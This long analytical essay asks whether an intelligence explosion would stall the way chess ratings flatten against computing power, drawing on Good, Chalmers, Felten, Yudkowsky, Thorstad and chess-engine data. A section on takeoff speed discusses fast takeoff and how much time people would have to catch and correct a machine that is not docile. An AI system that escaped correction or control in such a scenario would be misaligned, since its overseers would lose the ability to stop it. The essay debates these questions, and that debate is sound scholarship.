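# Whether returns to designing better machines diminish as they do in chess, and what complexity theory says about self-improvement

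## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and Felten's objection

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, and progress keeps speeding up until machines far surpass people. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and many writers call the outcome "the singularity". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its standard form in 1965. In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten objected that Good had taken for granted that a machine better than people at designing machines would be better by enough to keep the process going.

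### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mainly about how brains work and represent meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

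The claim about better designs follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps between them in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each machine after that.

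Even if each machine designs a better one, the total improvement may be small. Chalmers gives the case of a 10 percent increase in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, every machine is more intelligent than the one before it, but the total gain approaches only about 21 percent over the starting level.

An explosion therefore needs a further premise, that each machine is enough better at design than the last to give its successor an equally large advance. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and words it as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising place to attack. He also notes that it need not hold without limit. If a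 hundred steps of a fixed size would take machines from just above human level to far above it, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps.

Good did not claim to know what the later machines would be like. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His uncertainty is reasonable, since nobody has built these machines, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the missing premise is a claim about those same machines.

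### Returns, feedback and growth

In economics, returns are the extra output that extra input brings. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory make six improvements a year. The researchers are the input and the improvements are the output. If ten more researchers raise the total to nine, returns are diminishing, because the first ten added six improvements and the second ten added three.

Feedback occurs when a process's output becomes part of its input. A savings account with 100 dollars at 1 percent interest earns 1 dollar in the first year and, because that dollar stays in the account, 1.01 dollars in the second. The laboratory would also have feedback if its improvements could do research. If six improvements did the work of one more researcher, for example, it would start the next year with the equivalent of eleven researchers. Because a laboratory can have both feedback and diminishing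 returns, evidence of diminishing returns alone does not show that progress will slow down.

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. It is exponential when the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, as in 100, 200, 400, 800. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, which may be long or short, as Felten points out in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the opening post of a series on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An account at 1 percent interest takes about 70 years to double. Computing power doubled every 18 months, under the rule of thumb known as Moore's law.

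Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which machines as capable as people design their own processors. Their speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so if nothing interfered, the speed would pass every finite limit within that time. If the doublings instead took 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, and so on (a year divided by one, two, three, four), growth would still be faster than any exponential, but the intervals would have no finite sum, so the speed would never become infinite.

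Felten doubts that machine intelligence will do anything like this, because virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. He noted that human population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. He accepted that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether there was still room to reach 10 or 100 percent a year. The philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He cites a well-known 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Christiano's figures do refute the claim that faster-than-exponential growth hardly ever happens, but they can't be used to predict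 when it will stop.

Exponential growth may also be too slow to count as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

### Felten's objection

Felten made his main argument on 4 January 2018 in a second post for CITP, *Why Self-Improvement Isn't Enough*. Having set aside infinite growth, he takes exponential growth as the obvious reading of the singularity claim and asks whether it would amount to an explosion. He uses Moore's law as a historical test. Computing power grew roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, which mattered a great deal, but the effect on society was gradual. Felten argues that this is because people value computing power only for what they can turn it into, such as better health, and each further doubling adds less of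 that.

For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. Felten supposes that designing machines works the same way, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its performance as a designer. In that case, he argues, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion.

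Felten poses all this as a "what if" and writes that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design resembles chess. He treats it as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. Having studied that theory deeply, he finds chess-like returns "very plausible". A few days later, in the third post for CITP, he summarized his view more mildly, writing that exponential improvements in the inputs to AI systems "sometimes" lead to less-than-exponential improvement in performance.

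That is enough to defeat Good's "unquestionably", because a plausible alternative undermines a claim of certainty even if nobody has proved the alternative. Felten also concludes that those who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof and must explain why machine design would have the kind of feedback an explosion requires. Thorstad has since defended this demand more fully. He argues that accelerating growth that lasts while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude is improbable on its face, so it needs strong evidence to be credible. In his view, it is not enough that physics permits such growth or that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

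Anyone who says that an intelligence explosion will happen needs to explain how the returns to designing better machines would allow it, but someone who says only that the chance is large enough to prepare for has much less to show. If Felten went from saying that chess-like returns are plausible to saying that an explosion is unlikely, he would need a reason to think that machine design resembles chess in the relevant way. The support in his post is his judgement as a specialist, the single example of chess, and the remark about health.

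People who took an intelligence explosion seriously already knew that returns might diminish as they do in chess. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had described this possibility five years earlier as an "intelligence fizzle". According to this account, a linear gain in performance on most interesting tasks in computer science requires exponentially more computing power, so a machine that puts effort into improving itself gets less and less back. He also described a case in which growth continues roughly as the world economy's has and one in which it explodes, and he treated the choice among the three as an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". More recently, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to meet Felten's demand with empirical evidence, arguing that feedback could overcome diminishing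 returns once AI systems automate AI research.

### Four questions in one comparison

The comparison with chess combines four questions, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the others.

The history of computer chess bears most directly on how playing strength responds to computing power, although better algorithms also contributed to the rise in ratings. Chess does not seem to be unusual. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found exponential increases in computing power alongside only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, none of which measures how well a machine designs other machines.

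The chess history shows how skill responds to computing power and algorithms, but Felten's argument about machine design concerns how design ability responds to intelligence, which could follow a different curve. Chalmers suggests that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. His example is Turing, whose relatively small advantage over an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that plenty of people in Turing's day surpassed Turing in intelligence and yet were far worse at designing intelligent machines. If he is right, this weakens Felten's analogy as well as Chalmers's example, because skill at a game would be a poor guide to skill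 at design.

Each improvement can also be harder to find than the last. The rules of chess stay the same however strong the programs become, but the problems left in a research field change as people work through it. Thorstad compares research to fishing a pond without restocking it, where the remaining fish are the ones that are hard to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, and that AIs doing the research would therefore face it too.

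Finally, can anyone add more resources? Between 1971 and 2014, by an estimate that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued anyway, because the industry poured in vastly more labour and capital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a formula that keeps the effort and the difficulty apart, which Thorstad gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

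Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If both double, progress continues at its old rate. Chess differs most from machine design in how optimization power grows. An AI system that does research adds to the effort going into the next system, while a chess program doesn't get a faster computer by winning more games. This feedback also has limits. If one tenth of the work cannot go any faster, speeding up the other nine tenths makes the whole at most ten times faster, and chip factories and power supplies take time to build.

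### Time to notice and correct mistakes

Good's proviso that the machine be docile links his argument to catastrophic risk. If the machine is not docile, people need time to discover this and respond, and the returns to machine design affect how much time they have. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, life goes on mostly as before for centuries. In his middle scenario, the world economy comes to double in somewhere between a month and a year, which is unprecedented but still "gives humans some chance to react". Bostrom considers faster possibilities, including a takeoff within minutes, hours or days. In one of his models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Someone who assumed that growth would continue at the pace of the first doubling would greatly overestimate the time left.

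Slower growth would give people more chances to test a system and change it before a much more capable one arrives. It would not make a dangerous machine safe, since even linear progress can carry a system past human ability. Yudkowsky says fast growth need not end badly, because the outcome would depend on the machine's goals.

Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of speed with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. At the same rate of multiplication but without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer this as an argument by analogy. He especially stresses that Fermi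 had calculated beforehand roughly when the reaction would start to sustain itself, whereas no one had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a general AI system.

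## How chess programs turn computing power into playing strength

Chess programs play better on faster computers mainly because they can look further ahead. Each extra move they look ahead multiplies the computation required, which is the main source of the diminishing returns in Felten's example.

### Searching a tree of moves

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree. The current position is the root, every legal move leads to a new position, and every reply leads to another. No computer can follow the tree from an ordinary position to the end of the game, so a program stops at some depth and scores each position there. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. A simple scoring rule adds up the pieces on each side and adjusts for factors such as king safety. Stockfish, a free program that has been at or near the top of the rating lists for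 years, has used a neural network to score positions since 2020.

The program then works back from the scores to the root, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose it has two moves. The first wins a pawn but allows a reply that wins a bishop, which leaves the program about two pawns behind. The second wins nothing and allows no damaging reply, so it scores zero. A program that searches one ply ahead takes the pawn, but one that searches two plies ahead finds the reply and plays the second move.

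The program doesn't have to examine every branch. If it has already scored the quiet move at zero, it can drop the pawn capture as soon as it finds the reply that wins the bishop. The opponent may have even stronger replies, but none of them could make the capture worth playing. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the program's choice. With ten legal moves in every position, a full six-ply search ends in a million positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces that to about 2,000. Modern programs also search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them, at the risk of missing a good one, and search forcing moves such as checks more deeply.

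Even with pruning, the work grows exponentially with depth. The effective branching factor, b, is the average factor by which each ply multiplies it. A search to a depth of d plies therefore examines roughly N positions, where

N = b^d, and so d = log N / log b

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a branching factor of 10 as its example. Four plies then take 10,000 evaluations and six plies take 1,000,000. With a branching factor of 2, a million evaluations would be enough for about 20 plies. Doubling the computing power adds one ply if the factor is 2, but only 0.3 of a ply if it is 10. A lower factor lets a program search much deeper with the same computing power, but depth still grows only with the logarithm of that power. If every ply added the same number of rating points, a graph of rating against that logarithm would be a straight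 line.

The branching factor of real programs has fallen substantially. Stockfish's data page gives figures for a search from the starting position. By the formula above, version 17's branching factor in that search is about 2.3 at a depth of 10 plies and 1.5 at 49 plies. Version 10 had to search about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach 49 plies.

Selective pruning also means that two programs searching to the same nominal depth can examine different amounts of the tree. *Experiments*, a page on chess programmer Ed Schröder's website rebel13.nl, reports equal-depth matches between Stockfish 8 and his older program ProDeo. ProDeo scored 92 percent at four plies, because Stockfish prunes so much at that depth, and 30 percent at twelve.

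### What a rating difference means

The rating system devised by Arpad Elo predicts the score of a match from the difference between the players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If player A's rating is D points higher than player B's, A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 1/1.56, or about 64 percent. A 200-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 1/1.32, or about 76 percent.

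The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would not change any prediction. Rescaling the ratings could also turn a straight line into an exponential curve without changing any prediction, which raises the separate question of whether Elo points are the right unit for measuring progress.

### Sixty years of chess programs

Thompson, Ge and Manso assembled a history of chess programs from Alex Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They took ratings up to 2006 from games against people and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, because by then the programs were too strong for human opponents. They measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second, which grew by a factor of about a hundred million over the whole period.

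A straight line through 31 of the programs rises by 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 points per doubling. By the Elo formula, a program with ten times the computing power should score 80 percent against its slower opponent. The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. IBM's engineers used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, when they planned the hardware for Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

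The programs with the most computing power were mostly the later ones, which also had better pruning and better scoring rules. A regression on computing power alone attributes the effects of those improvements to computing power, so the 88 percent figure can't be read as the share of progress that faster hardware produced. Positions per second also depend on how efficiently the programmers wrote their code. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they credit the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". To show that computing power causes improvement, they rely on engineers' experiments, such as running a weather model for two hours instead of one.

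The table sets the chess result beside those for the other four fields:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | average error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
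| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% | 33 |

The weather result is the strongest of the four. The error in three-day forecasts by the American weather agency NOAA fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees between 1972 and 2017, closely tracking the growth in its computing power. The protein result rests on five systems, the only ones whose computing power the researchers could work out after reading about 200 papers. In Go, about half the variation in playing strength comes from something other than computing power, and one known jump came from a new search algorithm in 2006.

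For oil, the researchers dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. They also removed a downward trend before fitting the line. If computing power had stayed the same, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. The problem kept getting harder, as in Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing. The 43-point gain can't continue for long, since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

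### Where the line bends

On a straight line of this kind, each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, with no upper limit. The first 242 points take ten times the original computing power and the next 242 take a hundred times the original, so returns to each unit of computing power diminish steeply. They diminish even faster if each doubling adds fewer points than the last.

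Early experimenters looked for this further flattening by having a program play copies of itself, and most of them didn't find it. In 1982 Ken Thompson matched versions of his program Belle that differed by one ply of search. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points per ply, with no decline up to eight plies. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) noted that in chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent seemed to score about 80 percent at every depth, whereas in Othello and checkers the benefit of an extra ply shrank with depth.

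Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that these experiments used too few games to show a decline. Ken Thompson's matches lasted 20 games each. If a player scores 75 percent over 20 games, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent, or a lead of between about 40 and 480 rating points. Heinz calculated that a test for diminishing returns would need at least 1,000 games per match.

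He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, and played it against itself in seven matches. One copy always searched one ply deeper than the other, and both kept their normal pruning and extensions. The first report covered 17,150 games, and Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000. Haworth (2002), in *Self-play*, gives the full results:

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Rating gain |
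|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

Searching seven plies instead of six gains 169 points, while searching twelve instead of eleven gains 84. Haworth reanalysed the results and found a downward trend with more than 99.9 percent confidence when even depths are compared with even and odd with odd. The first step goes against this trend, and he left open whether each extra ply is worth more than the last at shallow depths. In Schröder's figures, this seems to depend on the program. For Stockfish 9, an extra ply was worth 23 points at a depth of one, 254 at a depth of eight and around 30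 in the mid-twenties. For ProDeo, the gain began at 429 points and fell almost from the start.

Stockfish's branching factor also falls as it searches deeper, so each further ply multiplies the computation by a smaller factor. Doubling the thinking time avoids this problem because each step increases computation by the same factor. In Schröder's matches between copies of Stockfish 9, the copy with twice the thinking time gained 109 points when its opponent had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points at one minute and 66 at two. At 5, 10 and 20 minutes it gained 46, 52 and 45 points, but those matches had only 100 or 200 games, too few to tell whether the decline had stopped.

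More recent Stockfish data come from tens of thousands of games in which version 14 received extra time against version 17. The gain per doubling depended heavily on the opening positions. From openings that favour one side, version 14 gained about 62 points per doubling as its time rose from 10 to 40 seconds a game, and about 42 points for the doubling from 240 to 480 seconds. From balanced openings, the gains were 49 and 12 points. Version 17 always had 10 seconds in the faster games and 60 in the slower ones.

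In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a post on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Kai fitted a rule of thumb to the program Komodo 5, in which doubling the thinking time from t seconds per move adds 107 × t^(−0.20) Elo points. Each doubling then adds about 87 percent as much as the one before. Starting from one second per move, infinitely many doublings would add only about 820 points, which would put Komodo's limit near 4000. At a constant 73 points per doubling, a dozen doublings would add more than that. Kai described the extrapolation to infinity as speculation, but whatever the exact numbers, gains that shrink by a fixed percentage with each doubling have a finite total, while constant gains add up without limit.

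### Draws and the ceiling of perfect play

In Heinz's results, the gains from searching deeper shrank as depth increased because the deeper copy won less often and drew more often, while its losses stayed at around a tenth of the games. The shallower copy still chose worse moves, but it lost because of them less often. Schröder found the same pattern in a large database of games between programs. Draws made up 44 percent of games among programs rated 2800 or more, and 67 percent among those rated 3400 or more.

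Balanced openings make this worse. Stockfish's testers play each opening twice, swapping colours the second time. In the slowest games between versions 14 and 17, 92 percent of the pairs from balanced openings were tied, against 49 percent from lopsided openings. Some of the flattening therefore comes from the game itself, because a balanced position leaves even a strong player little to exploit.

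Chess also has an absolute limit. Every position has a best result that a player can force, and no amount of computing power can improve on perfect play. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten estimates how far away that limit is. Suppose a program makes a less than optimal move in 1 percent of positions and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. The program then errs about once every two games. If it plays the other half of its games perfectly and scores half the points in them, it scores at least 25 percent overall against a perfect opponent, even if every error loses. By the Elo formula, the perfect player's rating is then at most about 200 points higher.

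Felten simplified the arithmetic. If errors occur at random, about 60 percent of games contain none (0.99^50 is 0.605). The program would then score at least 30 percent, and the gap would be at most about 145 points, which slightly strengthens his argument.

Felten used an estimate of around 3600 for the rating of perfect play, made by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master. Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 at the time and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to level off within a few years.

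Regan describes two ways of reaching such a figure in his blog post *The New Chess World Champion*. The first is to measure how much worse players' moves are than a strong program's choices, plot this against the players' ratings, and extend the curve to zero error, which gives a rating of 3570. The second uses draws. If a human rated 2800 can draw just one game in 50 against a program, the human scores 1 percent, and the rating formula puts the program no higher than about 3600. Regan also mentions a separate estimate of 4000 to 4500, based on the diminishing gains from faster hardware.

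He has since widened his range, and his seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), suggest 3500 to 4000 as reasonable for perfect play. He considers it plausible that the best programs, if they varied their moves a little, could score at least 25 percent against any opponent, in which case no player could have a rating above the 3800s. He also warns that the program he uses to judge moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 in the mode he runs it. His measurements can't resolve differences above that level, so any estimate of the ceiling from them is an extrapolation. One straight-line fit to games from late 2024 put perfect play at 3193, below the ratings of existing programs.

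A rating has meaning only relative to the other players on the same list, so a rating above 4000 on one list is no evidence against a ceiling of 3600 on another. Thompson and colleagues give Stockfish 3547 in July 2021, and the Stockfish project reports that version 15.1 later exceeded 4000 on some lists, but the project cautions in its FAQ that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. In July 2018, Stockfish 9 was rated 3491 on one list run by the testing group CCRL, 3381 on the same group's list for slower games, and 3387 on a list run by another group, CEGT.

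Direct matches are more informative. In games of about five seconds per side, Stockfish's testers found version 15 to be between 428 and 514 points stronger than version 9, which led the rating lists a few months after Felten wrote. Progress at that speed didn't stop within a couple of years. But programs make more mistakes when they have so little time, which leaves more room for improvement. Felten's prediction holds up better for slow games from balanced positions, where there is much less room. At 60 seconds a game, version 17 beat version 14 by 72 points from balanced openings, and the lead shrank to 7 points when version 14 had eight times as long to think.

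### Hardware against algorithms

Running chess programs on hardware from a different period helps separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better hardware, which are mixed together in the historical record. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a single processor from 1994. Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors and examined 200 million positions per second. They also cite evidence that old programs play much better on modern hardware.

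Better software alone can make a chess program much stronger. In the five-second games of Stockfish's release tests, all versions had the same time and hardware, and version 15 finished 555 to 661 rating points above version 7, depending on the openings. According to the 1957–2019 line, a gain of that size would otherwise take a few hundred times the computing power. The comparison is rough because games between versions of one program may exaggerate rating differences, and the line includes some algorithmic progress.

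Extra thinking time can substitute for a faster computer. In games of ten seconds, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well. In games of 60 seconds, the developers put the factor at 16, although the published match results only go up to eight times, at which version 17 was still ahead. The better algorithm made up for a larger gap in computing power when both programs had more of it. This makes it hard to assign fixed shares of the credit to algorithms and computing power, because the value of each depends on the other.

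It also shows that rating points can mislead. From balanced openings at equal time, version 17 led version 14 by 108 points in the faster games and 72 in the slower ones, but version 14 needed a larger multiple of time to catch up in the slower games. The newer algorithm's advantage, measured in computing power, therefore grew at longer times even though its rating lead shrank.

### Playing better and designing better

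Heinz changed the search depth of a finished program, and Schröder changed its thinking time. In both cases the program stayed the same, so their results describe the returns to playing with more computing power. Thompson and colleagues compared programs that people had improved over six decades, but they also plotted strength against computing power. None of them measured how much work the programmers did, how capable they were, or how much harder each new improvement was to find.

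The nearest equivalent in chess to the curve Felten's argument needs would compare the effort put into developing a program with the resulting gain in playing strength on fixed hardware. Researchers have studied this relation separately, and it need not have the same shape as the curves for search. A program could gain almost nothing from another doubling of its thinking time while its programmers were still finding easy ways to make it play as well in a tenth of the time. It could also gain a great deal from faster hardware after its programmers had run out of ideas.

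## Whether the choice of scale decides the answer

Progress in computer chess is linear only on the Elo scale. In the post for Princeton CITP that introduced the chess example, Felten called Elo "the natural measure of chess-playing skill". Several readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. If they are right, the chess record is poor support for Felten's analogy, because the same games also fit exponential progress.

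### Exponentiating Elo

Felten took up the objection in his next post for Princeton CITP and called the alternative scale ExpElo. A player's ExpElo rating is the exponential of the player's Elo rating. With the constants of the Elo formula, a rating of R becomes a strength of

s = 10^(R/400)

and player A's expected share of the points against player B becomes

E = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the Elo formula in different notation, with the ratio of two ratings in place of their difference. Suppose a program starts at 2400 and gains 50 points a year, which is Felten's figure for the historical rate. If the units of ExpElo make its starting strength 1, its progress looks like this:

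| Year | Elo | ExpElo | Expected score against the year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2400 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2800 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 3200 | 100 | 99% |

Elo and ExpElo ratings give the same expected scores, but Elo grows linearly while ExpElo grows exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years.

The change of scale also alters the apparent returns to computing power. On the historical line, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, which multiplies the ExpElo rating by about four, a less than proportional return. If someone squared every ExpElo rating and took square roots in the prediction formula, ten times the computing power would multiply the rating by about 16, and the returns would look more than proportional for the same games.

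Felten pointed out that this applies beyond chess. Exponentiating any measure that grows linearly gives one that grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm of a measure that grows exponentially gives one that grows linearly. But no player can exceed perfect play on either scale.

### Order, distance and zero

Felten defended Elo as the natural choice. Arpad Elo proposed his system long before this debate about AI, and chess officials adopted it. The U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes such as master, expert, A and B, each 200 Elo points wide. So Felten didn't choose the scale to suit his argument. But the step from class B to class A may not be the same amount of skill as the step from expert to master, since the federation could have chosen equal widths for convenience.

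A commenter, Sami Liedes, thought that the choice between Elo and ExpElo missed the point. He wrote that we really only have a ranking of players by skill, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary and the growth rate of those numbers isn't evidence of anything. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess".

Liedes was describing an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI is improving need at least an interval scale, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one.

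Elo ratings measure the gaps between chess players as well as their order. Under the Elo formula, a 100-point lead means the same expected score between two beginners as between two grandmasters, which a ranking alone could not predict. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Elo among the "toy" metrics, whose units are crisp but don't directly reflect the quantities people care about. Elo's units describe match results, which can't show whether equal odds of winning amount to equal steps in skill.

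Percentages also require a true zero. A rise from 2400 to 2640 is 10 percent, but if the federation added 500 points to every rating, the same rise would be about 8 percent. This is a problem for Good's defenders as well as for Felten, because Chalmers's proportionality thesis has no definite meaning until someone supplies ratio scales for both intelligence and design ability.

### Error rates

Felten thought that other AI tasks escaped the difficulty. An image-recognition system, for instance, has an error rate, the fraction of pictures it labels wrongly, and he considered this a clear natural measure. He built a small model on it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. People's error rate stays constant while the machine's falls exponentially and at some point drops below it. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, the average value of a decision is

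V = R − (R − W) × e

where e is the error rate of whoever makes the decision.

Suppose that people err in 5 percent of cases, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the machine's error rate halves every year. People make the decisions as long as the machine is worse, so the average value stays at 0.95. One year after the machine matches them, the value is 0.975, and after three years it is 0.994. Half of all the improvement the machine can ever bring comes in the first year, and seven eighths within three. Over a long period, the curve looks like a single step, flat until the machine overtakes people and nearly flat again soon afterwards.

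Felten added that a better solution to one task might help with others, and that people might use more of a task's output once it improved. If one of those other tasks is AI research, the first effect is the feedback that Good's argument depends on, and the model leaves it out.

The curve flattens because the model assumes a best possible outcome, R. That suits picture labelling, where nobody can do better than label every picture correctly. One of Felten's readers objected that we can learn little about intelligence in general from bounded tasks unless intelligence has a meaningful bound too. Machine design has no obvious equivalent of a perfect score. A team that halves the computing power needed to train a model can try to halve it again. Physics and mathematics presumably set a limit, but we can't tell from an error rate how far away it is.

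The model also understates the value of reliability when a task needs many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the work, the chance of finishing n steps is p^n:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
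| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate of a single step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent. For a task of fixed length, the curve still flattens, but later. The length of task that the system can finish half the time keeps growing, about tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. If errors fall exponentially, as Felten supposes, this length rises exponentially.

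The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. In real work, people and AI systems often notice and repair mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than they appear in the table, although an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. Even so, the error rate is ambiguous in the same way as Elo, because the same steady fall in errors produces a flattening curve when measured by value per decision and an exponential one when measured by task length.

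### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad generalizes the argument about scale, claiming that intelligence grows sublinearly in quantities such as processing speed and memory, so doubling them less than doubles intelligence. Besides the linear gains in chess, Go and the other fields that Thompson and colleagues surveyed, he cites the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He invites anyone who considers ratings and forecast errors poor stand-ins for intelligence to offer other measures that show consistent exponential increase, but he thinks nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

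The argument here depends on the word "plausible", because ExpElo already rises exponentially. Thorstad can fairly reject ExpElo as a measure of intelligence, and he is right to ask those who claim millionfold increases what they mean by intelligence. But his own claim that intelligence has grown only linearly also needs a scale. Without an account of what being twice as intelligent means, it is no better founded than the claim that intelligence has grown 33 million times.

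He also draws too strong a conclusion from sublinearity. If intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, he writes, exponential growth in intelligence would require capacity to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of computing power, as Elo ratings roughly do, but not if it follows the square root. Quadrupling computing power then only doubles intelligence, but exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at half the rate. Computing power doubles 25 times over Thorstad's fifty years, so intelligence would grow by a factor of about 5,700 under the square root and by 25 equal steps under the logarithm.

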